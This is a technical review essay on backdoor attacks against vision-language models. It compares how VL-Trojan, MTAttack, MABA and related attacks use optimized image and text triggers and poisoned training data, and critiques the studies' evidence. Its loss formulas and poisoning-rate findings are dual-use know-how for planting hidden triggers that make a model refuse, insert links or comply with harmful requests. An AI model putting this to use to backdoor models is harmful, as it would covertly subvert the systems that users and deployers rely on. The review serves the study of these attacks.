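Liang and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities for each patch in the ablation, so readers can't plot ASR against the amount of separation. They also don't state the patch sizes or the values of α and β. If the ordinary patch was smaller than the optimized ones, some of the gap in ASR would come from size.

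VL-Trojan's advantage over an ordinary patch depends heavily on how much data the attacker poisons. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the ordinary patch reached 37.30%. Halving the number of poisoned examples reduced it to 0.66%, while VL-Trojan lost only about two points, so the gap grew from 62.5 to 97.2 points.

At a 0.1% poisoning rate, which meant 23 poisoned examples, VL-Trojan had an ASR above 80%, while the unoptimized triggers had ASRs close to zero. The generator would have had only those 23 photographs to train on, yet its patch also worked on the unrelated photographs in the test sets. One would expect this if the patch shifts embeddings in much the same direction whatever the picture shows.

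### Larger language models and examples in the prompt

Every version of OpenFlamingo has the same encoder, so the features stay the same as the language model grows. The unoptimized triggers usually had a higher ASR in the 9-billion-parameter version than in the 3-billion one. VL-Trojan's ASR was high in every version.

This fits the view that the encoder blurs the trigger instead of discarding it. Walmer and colleagues saw no such gain from a larger model when the detector often lost the patch completely.

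The OpenFlamingo versions differ in more than size, however. The 3-billion-parameter version uses a language model tuned to follow instructions, and the 9-billion version doesn't. The ordinary patch also did better in the 4-billion version, which uses a language model from another family, than in the largest one.

OpenFlamingo can also take in-context examples, which are correctly captioned pictures placed in the prompt before the picture it has to describe. Liang and colleagues tested the backdoored models with up to four clean examples. As the number of examples rose, the ASR of the unoptimized triggers fell, but VL-Trojan's stayed high.

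They suggest that the examples direct the model's attention to the ordinary content of the picture. An unoptimized trigger leaves features close to those of a clean image, so the model can easily revert to describing the image. A trigger that moves the features far away makes this harder. But the difference may arise simply because a weakly learned backdoor is easier to disrupt, whatever its features look like. Testing this would require training a backdoor with an unoptimized trigger on enough poisoned data to match VL-Trojan's ASR before adding the examples.

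### One target word

Liang and colleagues' ASR measures how often the model's reply contains a single target word. In the main experiments, that word is part of a fixed sentence, which is among the easiest kinds of reply to plant. An ASR of 99.82% therefore shows that the model recognizes the trigger almost every time, but not that an attacker could use the trigger to control longer or more varied answers.

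The target response affected the ASR even within this narrow format. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ASR changed when Liang and colleagues replaced "banana" with other objects, such as a turtle or a telephone. It tended to fall when they lengthened the target from one word to a six-word phrase.

The paper doesn't report how often the backdoored model mentions a banana when the trigger is absent. We can't infer this from the CIDEr scores, because they come from a different prompt format from the one used for training and for measuring the ASR. However, FTrojan's attacks failed, with ASRs between 0.10% and 1.42%. A model that can't detect its trigger should treat triggered images as clean, so a model trained on this few poisoned examples probably doesn't mention bananas at random.

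### Tests on other models

Liang and colleagues' preprint reports results only on OpenFlamingo, so evidence from other models and encoders has to come from later studies. *BackdoorVLM* tests VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with a 30-pixel patch in the bottom right corner. It describes the objective as minimizing the distance between triggered and clean embeddings, the reverse of Liang and colleagues' separation loss. This is probably a mistake for minimizing their similarity, but if the benchmark's code also minimizes distance, it tested a different trigger.

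The benchmark combined the patch with a text trigger. Further tests used single-trigger counterexamples like those of Walmer and colleagues, two for every poisoned example, to stop the models from relying on the text alone. The ASR with both triggers minus the ASR with text alone again measures how well the model detects the patch.

The table gives that difference in percentage points at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The target-directed patch, the benchmark's version of Walmer and colleagues' method, is optimized to resemble the target concept or picture in CLIP's feature space. It applies only to the last two goals.

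| Model and patch | Refusal | Extra sentence | Harmful compliance | Car to banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random noise | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, target-directed | – | – | – | 20.8 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | 89.5 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, random noise | 83.8 | 15.1 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, target-directed | – | – | – | 33.6 | 92.6 |
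| Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan | 92.6 | 44.7 | 97.6 | 25.1 | 92.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan's patch is far easier to detect than random noise. Some of this advantage may come from its fixed position, since the noise patch's position varies. But the target-directed patch is also fixed, in the centre of the image, and does much worse than VL-Trojan's. Making a patch distinctive therefore seems to work better on LLaVA-1.5 than making it resemble the target.

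The advantage is much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL. VL-Trojan beats random noise on every goal, but only by 9 points on refusal, and the target-directed patch does as well or better on the two goals it covers. The optimized patches can improve results less here because the model already detects random noise fairly well.

That last result is surprising, since the same kind of noise patch produced refusals on only 5.2% of inputs when Qwen2.5-VL trained on it without a text trigger. The counterexamples probably explain the difference. Among the examples that contain the text trigger, half have the patch and the false response, and half have neither. The model therefore learns to detect the patch within a group that is 50% poisoned, rather than among 20,000 clean examples. These scores measure how easy a patch is to detect when training includes counterexamples, so they don't predict how well the patch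 would work alone.

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues tested VL-Trojan as an image trigger on three models. Their version covers the whole picture with a faint pattern instead of using a patch, and they poisoned 400 images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for a single-target attack.

| Model and test set | VL-Trojan | Blended | Sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, Flickr30K | 94.40 | 98.00 | 78.80 |
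| MiniGPT-v2, COCO | 98.60 | 95.60 | 73.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30K | 99.90 | 99.80 | 93.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 98.80 | 99.50 | 93.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Flickr30K | 4.00 | 27.00 | 9.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, COCO | 99.50 | 44.80 | 66.60 |

On MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, an ordinary blended picture does about as well as the optimized trigger. With a whole-image trigger and this many poisoned examples, the later modules can learn the backdoor without the extra separation.

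Optimizing the trigger did help the attack on MiniGPT-v2 when the training and test photographs came from different collections. When the model was tuned on Flickr30K and tested on COCO, VL-Trojan's ASR was 90.20%, compared with 45.00% for the blended trigger. On LLaVA-1.5, both triggers reached 99.60%.

The Qwen2.5-VL results are much harder to explain. The same method worked on 99.50% of images in one dataset and 4.00% in Flickr30K. Wang and colleagues then kept the Flickr30K trigger fixed and changed only the response the model had to learn. The attack success rate was 4.00% for a description of a famous person, 8.70% for a road sign, 53.30% for text about harmful behaviour and 76.20% for a website link.

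All four runs used the same trigger, so differences in its features can't explain this range. Some responses may be easier to learn than others, or training may vary greatly from run to run. Either way, optimizing an image trigger with these losses doesn't guarantee a working backdoor.

### The 2025 journal version

The figures for OpenFlamingo come from the February 2024 preprint. Liang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in July 2025. In its abstract, they report a gain over other attacks of 15.68 points, down from 62.52 in the preprint. They also describe the image method there as "active reshaping of poisoned features" rather than an isolating and clustering strategy, and add that the attack is robust across model architectures.

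The abstract doesn't give the ASRs behind the new figure. If VL-Trojan's ASR stayed near 99.8%, the strongest competing trigger must have reached about 84%, more than twice the 37.30% in the preprint. The comparison may include stronger competitors or a different victim model. A higher poisoning rate could also explain the increase, since the ordinary patch's ASR rose from 0.66% to 37.30% in the preprint when the number of poisoned examples doubled.

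## Several triggers in one feature space

An attacker may want several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and output. VL-Trojan's separation and clustering losses deal with only one trigger at a time. Two triggers computed this way can each move image features far from the clean ones but into the same region. The modules after the encoder can then distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but not one trigger from the other, so the model may give the other trigger's output.

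When Wang and colleagues planted one sinusoidal trigger in LLaVA-1.5, it had an ASR of 93.00% on Flickr30K. They then planted four triggers, each using the same wave at a different offset and with its own target. The model gave the right target on 27.93% of triggered images and one of the other three targets on 69.43%. It still reacted to 97% of the images, but it chose the right target in only 29% of those cases, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

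Wang and colleagues call this problem inter-trigger interference and call the share of wrong targets the target confusion rate (TCR). With several targets, a low ASR can mean that the model misses the triggers or mixes them up, and the TCR distinguishes the two.

Neural networks can store several backdoors if the triggers are distinct. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) showed that one model can switch between backdoor tasks depending on the trigger in the input. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), four text triggers in one language model kept nearly perfect activation rates when all were enabled. Text triggers reach the language model as different words, whereas image triggers have to remain distinct after passing through the encoder.

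### One region for each trigger

Wang and colleagues presented MTAttack at AAAI 2026 as a way to keep the triggers apart. The attacker knows the victim's vision encoder but doesn't control the tuning. Each trigger is a pattern spread over the whole image. MTAttack computes all N triggers together and learns a centre for each in the encoder's feature space. Another centre, p₀, represents the clean images.

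The first constraint, Proxy Space Partitioning, assigns each trigger its own region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PSP} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log q_1 + \dots + \log q_N\big], \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{c_{i,i}}}{e^{c_{i,0}} + e^{c_{i,1}} + \dots + e^{c_{i,N}}}, \qquad c_{i,k} = \cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,p_k\big)$$

Here x̂_i is a photograph x with trigger i, E is the fixed encoder and p_k is the centre of region k. The fraction q_i is the probability that a simple classifier would assign the triggered image to the correct region. The loss falls when the image's encoding moves towards the centre of that region and away from the other centres.

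The second constraint, Trigger Prototype Anchoring, holds triggered images near their centre:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TPA} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E(\hat{x}_i)-p_i\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The triggers and centres together minimize L_PSP + λL_TPA, with λ = 0.001.

Suppose there are two triggers and the clean centre is (1, 0, 0). The table gives the first loss for four arrangements. In each, every triggered embedding lies exactly on its own centre, so the second loss is zero. The numbers are invented.

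| Effect of the triggers | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | L_PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2.20 |
| Both move images to the same place | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.72 |
| They move images to different places | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.10 |
| All three centres are 120° apart | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) | 0.74 |

In the third row, an image with trigger 1 has a similarity of 1 with its own centre and 0 with the other two. The fraction is e/(e + 1 + 1), or 0.58, and its negative logarithm is 0.55. Trigger 2 adds the same amount, for a total of 1.10.

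VL-Trojan's image-to-image terms are equal for the second and third rows, because each trigger's distance from the clean images and how well it clusters don't change between the two rows. MTAttack's first loss penalizes the second row because its triggers overlap.

If an image with trigger 1 lay at (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1, 0), its squared distance from the centre would be 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Multiplied by λ, this adds only 0.0004 to the total loss. The second constraint can have more influence on real embeddings, which may be much longer than these toy vectors.

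Neither published formula contains the embedding of a clean image, so nothing in them keeps p₀ near the clean images, and the loss could fall simply because p₀ moved. Wang and colleagues describe p₀ as the clean class, so their code presumably ties it to clean images in some other way, perhaps through its starting value. When there are several triggers, the formulas still push them away from one another, so they cannot all leave a photograph's embedding unchanged.

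### Results with one to eight targets

The table gives the ASR in per cent for four targets, averaged over the triggers, with the TCR in brackets. ReFool's triggers imitate reflections in glass.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30K | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | MiniGPT-v2, Flickr30K | MiniGPT-v2, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 27.93 (69.43) | 28.13 (69.98) | 21.03 (54.80) | 19.18 (49.00) |
| ReFool | 48.23 (50.25) | 50.60 (46.83) | 24.78 (61.48) | 26.38 (63.55) |
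| Blended | 92.35 (7.43) | 93.70 (6.13) | 71.95 (27.28) | 73.53 (24.88) |
| VL-Trojan | 92.18 (7.73) | 92.38 (7.43) | 75.83 (22.50) | 97.73 (1.83) |
| MTAttack | 98.13 (1.85) | 99.43 (0.58) | 99.03 (0.20) | 99.20 (0.03) |

On LLaVA-1.5, almost all of VL-Trojan's failures are cases where the model produces the wrong target, so MTAttack gains about six points on Flickr30K by making the triggers easier to tell apart. On MiniGPT-v2, the gain is 23 points on Flickr30K but only 1.5 on COCO. VL-Trojan's four triggers came from separate runs with different random seeds. They apparently landed in different regions of feature space in the COCO experiment, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

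MTAttack has almost no advantage with a single target, where there is no interference to remove. On LLaVA-1.5 and Flickr30K, it and VL-Trojan both achieve 99.90%, while an ordinary blended picture achieves 99.80%. MTAttack leads the blended trigger by 98.45% to 95.45% with two targets and by 96.83% to 92.75% with eight. Its lead on this dataset falls from 5.8 points with four targets to 4.1 with eight, although Wang and colleagues write that eight targets amplify the advantage further.

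The choice of competing triggers also favours MTAttack. The blended triggers were variations on one cartoon picture, and the sinusoidal ones differed only in offset. Four unrelated pictures or four waves with different frequencies might have caused less confusion, but Wang and colleagues did not test either.

MTAttack's triggers also worked on images from another dataset. With optimization and tuning on Flickr30K, MTAttack reached a four-target ASR on COCO of 99.28% for LLaVA-1.5 and 99.93% for MiniGPT-v2, compared with 93.95% and 74.78% for VL-Trojan.

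### How much data and how visible a trigger

Wang and colleagues used 400 poisoned images for one target and 800 per trigger for two or more targets, for a total of 3,200 with four targets and 6,400 with eight. They don't give the size of the clean training set, so the poisoning rate is unknown, but they supplemented that set with a public collection of 3,500 captioned images. If they used all of it, the poisoning rate was at most about 10% with one target and 48% with four. The other clean data would have made the true rates lower.

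Each trigger could change every pixel by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels, about 9% of the range. Whole-image triggers and this many poisoned images make the task much easier than in the preprint by Liang and colleagues, so the near-tie with one target doesn't contradict VL-Trojan's large gain in that preprint.

Reducing the pixel budget cost MTAttack little. The next table gives the four-target ASR on Qwen2.5-VL and Flickr30K, again with the TCR in brackets.

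| Largest change per pixel | VL-Trojan | MTAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 24/255 | 40.75 (46.20) | 95.55 (4.25) |
| 20/255 | 52.45 (44.00) | 91.25 (8.58) |
| 16/255 | 7.28 (35.98) | 91.83 (7.43) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger budget raises the ASR. Their results support this only loosely, because VL-Trojan did best at the middle setting and MTAttack did slightly better at 16 than at 20. They don't report repeated runs, and they didn't test the budget of 8/255 that some other studies use.

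### What the ablation leaves open

Wang and colleagues also trained with one constraint at a time, using four targets on LLaVA-1.5 and COCO, to see how much each contributes.

| Constraint | ASR (%) | TCR (%) | CIDEr on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning only | 98.78 | 1.23 | 127.82 |
| Anchoring only | 98.48 | 1.50 | 129.21 |
| Both | 99.43 | 0.58 | 129.37 |

Combining the two constraints works best, but either one alone works almost as well. This is surprising for anchoring, because its formula has no term that pushes the triggers apart. When Liang and colleagues optimized a patch for clustering alone, its ASR on COCO was only 16.64%.

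One possible explanation is that the centres start in different places. If each trigger only has to pull images towards its own starting point, the triggers will end up apart without any explicit separation. The stronger triggers and larger number of poisoned images may also make clustering sufficient. A useful control would fix the centres at random points and optimize the triggers towards them. Without this control, the ablation shows that computing the triggers with learned centres works, but not that it works because the space is partitioned.

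### Odd results on Qwen2.5-VL

MTAttack's lead is largest on Qwen2.5-VL, but some of the competing attacks failed there in ways that overlapping triggers can't fully explain. With two targets on Flickr30K, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, had an ASR and a TCR of exactly 49.20% each. A model that gave the same target for both triggers would produce this pattern. GPT-4o also rated the quality of its captions for clean images at only 2.45 out of 100, so the model may have been giving that target for nearly every image, with or without a trigger. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the targets appear on clean images, which would show whether it was.

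VL-Trojan's four-target result on COCO is even odder, with an ASR of 0.05% and a TCR of 70.08%. If the model had been unable to distinguish the triggers, about a quarter of the targets it gave would have been right, for an ASR of about 17.5%. It was wrong so consistently that it must have distinguished the triggers and linked them to the wrong outputs. A mix-up of labels in the experiment would have this effect, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

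### Does a trigger have to resemble its target?

Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor can succeed as long as triggered images are far from clean ones, even if they are also far from real images of the target. They support this with a t-SNE plot in which clean images, triggered images and real images of the target concept form separate groups. Like the earlier feature plot, it is weak evidence about distance.

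Their better evidence comes from keeping the triggers fixed and changing the outputs. On Qwen2.5-VL and Flickr30K, four MTAttack triggers had an ASR of 95.55% when the targets were descriptions of famous people, 96.80% for road signs, 94.60% for offers of harmful help and 96.08% for website links. A sentence containing a link has no obvious visual counterpart, so the triggers can't have succeeded by resembling one.

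VL-Trojan's losses, like MTAttack's, contain no target, although Wang and colleagues say that it and other earlier methods pull triggered images towards the target.

A trigger doesn't strictly need to be far from clean images to work, since the noise patch in *BackdoorVLM* succeeded once there was enough poisoned data. Distance isn't always sufficient either, since VL-Trojan and MTAttack both optimize for it, but in the single-target test on Qwen2.5-VL and Flickr30K, VL-Trojan's ASR was 4.00% and MTAttack's was 93.60%.

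If the trigger doesn't resemble the target, the projector and language model have to learn an arbitrary association between unfamiliar features and a text. Each new target therefore needs its own region of feature space and its own poisoned examples, and the model has no basis for interpreting a trigger that wasn't in its training data.

### A backdoor that accepts new targets

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, released in August 2026, describes an attack that lets the attacker choose targets after training. In each poisoned example, a small picture covers one corner of a larger photograph, and the caption describes the small picture. Because the small pictures vary, the model learns to describe whatever appears in the corner and ignore the rest, instead of learning a fixed list of associations. The attack trains the language model with LoRA and keeps the vision encoder frozen.

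To request a new output, the attacker uses a pretrained feature extractor to compute a pattern that has nearly the same effect on the features as a pasted picture of that output but is less recognizable. The pattern can be an abstract patch or faint noise within the same corner. The attacker doesn't paste the picture itself because people would notice it, and even a clean model described it on 43.33% of test images.

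The table shows the ASR in per cent on Flickr8k photographs, for small pictures absent from the poisoned data. The last row shows how often the model met the same criterion when given only the small picture.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | 92.00 | 80.33 | 81.67 |
| Abstract patch | 87.67 | 84.33 | 85.67 |
| Noise, up to 16/255 | 86.00 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
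| Noise, up to 8/255 | 69.00 | 60.67 | 64.67 |
| Small picture alone | 90.00 | 85.67 | 88.33 |

The abstract patch comes within three points of the last row on every model, so there is little room for a better trigger. Shrinking the small pictures from 64 to 32 pixels wide lowered the patch's ASR on LLaVA-1.6 to 67.67%, which suggests the encoder needs some minimum level of detail.

The photograph underneath also interferes with faint noise. In a test of one selected trigger, noise of up to 8/255 worked on 42.33% of new photographs. Blurring the corner first raised this to 92.17%.

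The attack doesn't need an existing picture of the target, because a text-to-image model can generate one from a caption. For 200 captions, triggers computed from such pictures had an ASR of 89.15% for the patch, 83.68% for the stronger noise and 53.68% for the weaker noise.

Fixed associations don't extend to new targets in this way. The study also trained MTAttack with ten trigger-target pairs, leaving one pair out of the poisoned data. MTAttack achieved 100% on the pairs in the training data and 0% on the missing one, compared with 92% for the programmable attack's pasted pictures and 86% for its stronger noise. The 0% is expected, because tuning never linked the missing pair's region to any text.

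These ASRs are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. An output counts as a success if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with that of the target caption, which allows substantial errors. One target caption described hot-air balloons at night, but an output describing balloons on a clear, sunny day scored 0.85. The study also doesn't report its poisoning rate, so we can't tell from it how few altered examples would teach the model the rule.

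The tested targets are less "arbitrary" than the title suggests, since they all describe things that a picture can show and the model can already recognize. MTAttack can link a trigger to a website address because its triggers need no meaning, but it has to do so during training. In the programmable attack, the trigger's features have to carry the target's visual content, because the model has nothing else from which to work out a new caption.

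## Unknown encoders and competing text triggers

VL-Trojan and MTAttack both compute their image triggers on the victim's own vision encoder. Zhong and colleagues argue that relying on access to this encoder limits an attack in practice. An attacker without this access can compute the trigger on a surrogate encoder or add a text trigger, which does not pass through the vision encoder.

### Patches computed on another encoder

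Liang and colleagues tried both on OpenFlamingo, whose encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer with 14-pixel tiles. They computed one patch on that encoder and one on each of three other CLIP encoders. The table gives the ASR on COCO in per cent.

| Encoder used to compute the patch | Design | Patch only | Patch and text trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | Transformer, 14-pixel tiles | 99.94 | 99.82 |
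| ViT-B/16 | Smaller transformer, 16-pixel tiles | 1.10 | 97.72 |
| ViT-H/14 | Larger transformer, 14-pixel tiles | 0.68 | 99.64 |
| RN50 | Convolutional network | 64.62 | 99.78 |

An ordinary noise patch had an ASR of 37.30% in what appears to be the same setting, higher than the patches optimized with ViT-B/16 or ViT-H/14 as the surrogate.

An image trigger learned on one encoder may not work on another because the two can respond differently to the same pixels. Encoders are trained to produce sensible features for photographs, so they tend to represent the same photographs as similar, but this training does little to make their similarities match for strange patterns. If the two feature spaces differed only by a rotation, the difference wouldn't matter, because VL-Trojan's image losses depend only on cosine similarities, which rotation preserves.

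For a small change δ to the pixels, the embedding moves by approximately Jδ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. The attacker chooses δ to move the surrogate's embedding a long way, but the victim's encoder has a different J. A 30×30 colour patch has 2,700 adjustable values. In the extreme case where each encoder responded to only one pattern of those values, and the two patterns were unrelated, they would typically overlap by 1/√2700, so a patch tuned perfectly to the surrogate would move the victim's features only about 2% as far. Real encoders respond to many patterns and share some of them, so transfer should usually be better.

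The same reasoning may explain why random noise might do better than a badly matched optimized patch. Noise contains a little of many patterns, whereas optimization concentrates the patch on those the surrogate responds to. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The odd result for the convolutional encoder

Liang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to structural differences between encoders, but this doesn't explain why RN50, the encoder least like the victim's, produced by far the best surrogate patch. Tile size doesn't explain it either, since ViT-H/14 has the same tile size as the victim's encoder and did worst. Training data probably doesn't explain the gap between RN50 and ViT-B/16, because OpenAI trained its public versions of both on the same image collection as ViT-L/14.

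Chance may explain much of the gap between 1.10% and 64.62%. Each figure appears to come from one patch and one tuned model, at a poisoning rate where small differences matter a lot. Doubling the number of poisoned examples took the ordinary patch from useless to partly effective, so a modest difference in visibility could produce a gap this large.

A later paper by some of the same researchers shows that an optimized trigger can perform erratically. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025), Liang, Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo on images that a diffusion model had repainted in another style, then tested it on ordinary photographs. One attack used Walmer and colleagues' two-trigger method, with the patch optimized on CLIP. The paper's supplement reports that this attack's ASR on COCO was 91.20% when 80% of the training set was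 in a realist style, 60.02% at 90%, 1.24% at 98% and 39.94% at 100%. A gradual change of style would not predict that sequence. A fair test of surrogate encoders would therefore need several patches per encoder and several training runs per patch.

### MABA's tests on other models

*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* also presents MABA, which avoids the transfer problem by not optimizing the pattern. The image trigger is a set of semi-transparent yellow ovals, chosen to stand out from natural textures. The attacker still uses a model to place them over regions that support the correct answer, so that the tuned model relies less on the picture's real content. A second version, MABA*, also puts special symbols around words in the instruction.

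The paper uses a score called ASR-G to measure how well each attack still works when the images are ordinary rather than repainted. ASR-G is the ASR on the user's data divided by the ASR on the attacker's data, with a maximum of 1. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, but the published scores fit the definition given here.) A score of 1 means that the ASR did not drop, but the attack may still have failed on some images.

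The table gives ASR-G for the two painting styles at a poisoning rate of 5%. The paper seems to swap the style names between its tables, so the names are omitted here.

| Attack | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| Ordinary patch | 0.13 and 0.18 | 0.15 and 0.19 | 0.94 and 0.01 |
| MABA, image only | 0.81 and 0.77 | 0.82 and 0.80 | 0.21 and 0.26 |
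| Two-trigger method, optimized patch | 1.00 and 0.54 | 1.00 and 0.56 | 0.09 and 0.04 |
| MABA*, image and text | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.17 and 0.15 |

Otter uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder as OpenFlamingo, so its results are not evidence of transfer between encoders. The two models also share a language model in these tests, and their scores unsurprisingly barely differ.

BLIP-2 is a better test because it uses a different encoder, ViT-G/14. The optimized patch's score collapses there, as expected if the patch doesn't transfer. But MABA's score also collapses, even though its pattern was never optimized for an encoder. The paper suggests that BLIP-2 resists poisoning because tuning changes fewer of its parameters. In a related test on LLaVA with only 3 million trainable parameters, no attack exceeded an ASR of 3.2%. But this can't fully explain the BLIP-2 results, because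 the blended image kept nearly all of its success there and the ordinary patch did so in one style. The paper gives only ratios for BLIP-2, so readers can't tell how well any attack worked there to begin with.

MABA's headline gain over the ordinary patch is 36.4 points, from an average of 0.318 to 0.682. These averages don't match the published entries, which average about 0.27 and 0.61. The gain also comes entirely from the two models that share an encoder. On BLIP-2, MABA's average is lower than the ordinary patch's.

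### Triggers with recognizable content

Two other attacks suggest that a trigger may transfer better if it imitates something many encoders recognize. *BackdoorVLM* optimized its target-directed patch on CLIP and also used it against Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder. On Qwen2.5-VL, the patch was easier to detect than random noise for both goals it covers, though its fixed position may have helped.

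*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* also assumes access only to a public surrogate encoder. Its abstract patches worked about as well as pasted pictures on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2. These models have different encoders, so one surrogate could not have matched all three. However, a public CLIP surrogate could be the same encoder that LLaVA-1.6 uses.

Any encoder trained on many photographs will have features for bananas or portraits. VL-Trojan's separation loss instead moves an image in whatever direction takes it furthest from the clean ones, with no target that encoders share. This could explain the difference in transfer, but the attacks also differ in their victims, poisoned data and criteria for success. Nobody has compared the two kinds of trigger with the same surrogate and victim.

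An attacker can also poison more data instead of optimizing the trigger. In a training set of 350,000 examples, the ordinary patch in the MABA experiments had an ASR of 81.32% on COCO at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. That rate would mean 700 altered examples, about 12 times the 58 with which Liang and colleagues' ordinary patch failed at 0.25%. The blended image reached 99.48% in the same dataset. Not knowing the encoder therefore hinders an attacker most when they can alter only a few dozen examples.

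### VL-Trojan's text trigger

VL-Trojan's text trigger is a short string of characters added to the instruction. Its objective resembles the separation loss for images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(T(\hat{t}_i),\,T(t_i)\big)$$

Here t_i is a clean instruction, t̂_i is the same instruction with the trigger, and T is a text encoder. A search builds the trigger one character at a time and keeps the candidates that make the instruction's embedding least similar to the original. The search needs the encoder's outputs but not its parameters.

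With this text trigger, all three surrogate attacks reached an ASR of at least 97.72%. Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the text trigger depends less on access to the victim than the image trigger does. But the result doesn't show that the surrogate patch started to work, because a model that ignored the patch and responded only to the text would have scored just as well.

Training with the text trigger alone would show whether it accounts for the recovery, but Liang and colleagues report this only at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, where its ASR was 0.96%. The surrogate tests used a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the MABA experiments tested other text triggers on the same version of OpenFlamingo with the same training data. A six-character trigger had an ASR of 4.78%, a twelve-character one reached 54.38%, and a six-character string of rare symbols exceeded 99%. A suitable text trigger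 could therefore account for the whole recovery.

The model may also have learned to combine weak signals from the patch and the text. Removing the patch from the test images while keeping the text trigger would distinguish these explanations. If the text alone activates the backdoor, an attacker who can alter the image but not the user's instruction cannot trigger it.

### Why the text crowds out the image

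*BackdoorVLM* ran that check at a poisoning rate of about 1%. With VL-Trojan's two triggers, LLaVA-1.5 refused 100.0% of inputs that contained both, 100.0% of those with only the text and 0.0% of those with only the patch. Across four trigger pairs and two models, the image trigger alone never exceeded 11.2% on any goal. During five epochs of training with the noise patch and its text trigger, the patch alone stayed near zero.

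The model may still be able to detect the patch. Suppose a linear readout gives clean inputs a score of −5 and produces the false reply whenever the score is above 0. Training raises the score to +5 for inputs that contain both triggers, then stops. Each trigger's share of this 10-point rise is proportional to the square of its signal, because its contribution is its signal times its weight, and the weight grows in proportion to the signal. The numbers below are invented.

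| Strength of image signal (text = 1) | Score, text only | Score, image only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.7 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the image signal is 70% as strong as the text signal, yet the image alone does not produce the false reply. Training does not push the model to give the image more weight, because the two triggers always appear together in the poisoned examples and the model already produces the false reply for those.

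The results for concept substitution fit this account. Replacing cars with bananas was hard even with a text trigger, so an image trigger had more room to help. With the benchmark's simplified version of MABA*, the text trigger alone achieved 47.7% on LLaVA-1.5, and both triggers together achieved 62.5%.

### Adding examples with only one trigger

The single-trigger counterexamples in *BackdoorVLM* encourage the model to use the image as well as the text. The next table gives the ASR in per cent with both triggers and, in brackets, with the text trigger alone.

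| Model and image trigger | Refusal | Extra sentence | Harmful compliance | Car to banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random noise | 81.7 (79.1) | 45.6 (42.6) | 24.0 (19.7) | 26.8 (23.2) | 49.6 (45.9) |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | 98.8 (9.3) | 96.8 (0.2) | 99.3 (0.1) | 62.6 (2.1) | 77.8 (26.8) |
| LLaVA-1.5, MABA* | 92.8 (80.0) | 63.8 (18.0) | 97.6 (3.1) | 46.5 (2.6) | 57.0 (19.2) |
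| Qwen2.5-VL, random noise | 93.6 (9.8) | 67.1 (52.0) | 76.8 (8.4) | 16.4 (3.2) | 84.7 (8.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan | 98.4 (5.8) | 66.8 (22.1) | 98.9 (1.3) | 33.8 (8.7) | 92.7 (0.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MABA* | 100.0 (7.3) | 79.2 (7.3) | 98.3 (1.4) | 34.1 (1.4) | 94.6 (4.0) |

The image part alone again had almost no effect, but here that is the correct behaviour because the counterexamples teach the model to answer honestly when it detects only the image trigger.

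With random noise, LLaVA-1.5 behaved almost the same whether or not the patch was present. It refused about 80% of the time, although only half of the training examples with the text trigger had the refusal as their reply. A model that can't detect the patch can still refuse this often because every refusal starts with the same words, while honest answers start in many different ways. If the model picks the most likely next word, it can refuse most of the time even when the refusal has only half of the total probability.

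With VL-Trojan's patch, LLaVA-1.5 refused on 98.8% of inputs with both triggers but only 9.3% with the text trigger alone. The frozen encoder therefore passes on enough information about this patch for the later modules to use it reliably. The same patch had appeared useless by itself under ordinary training because it competed with the text trigger, not because the encoder failed to detect it.

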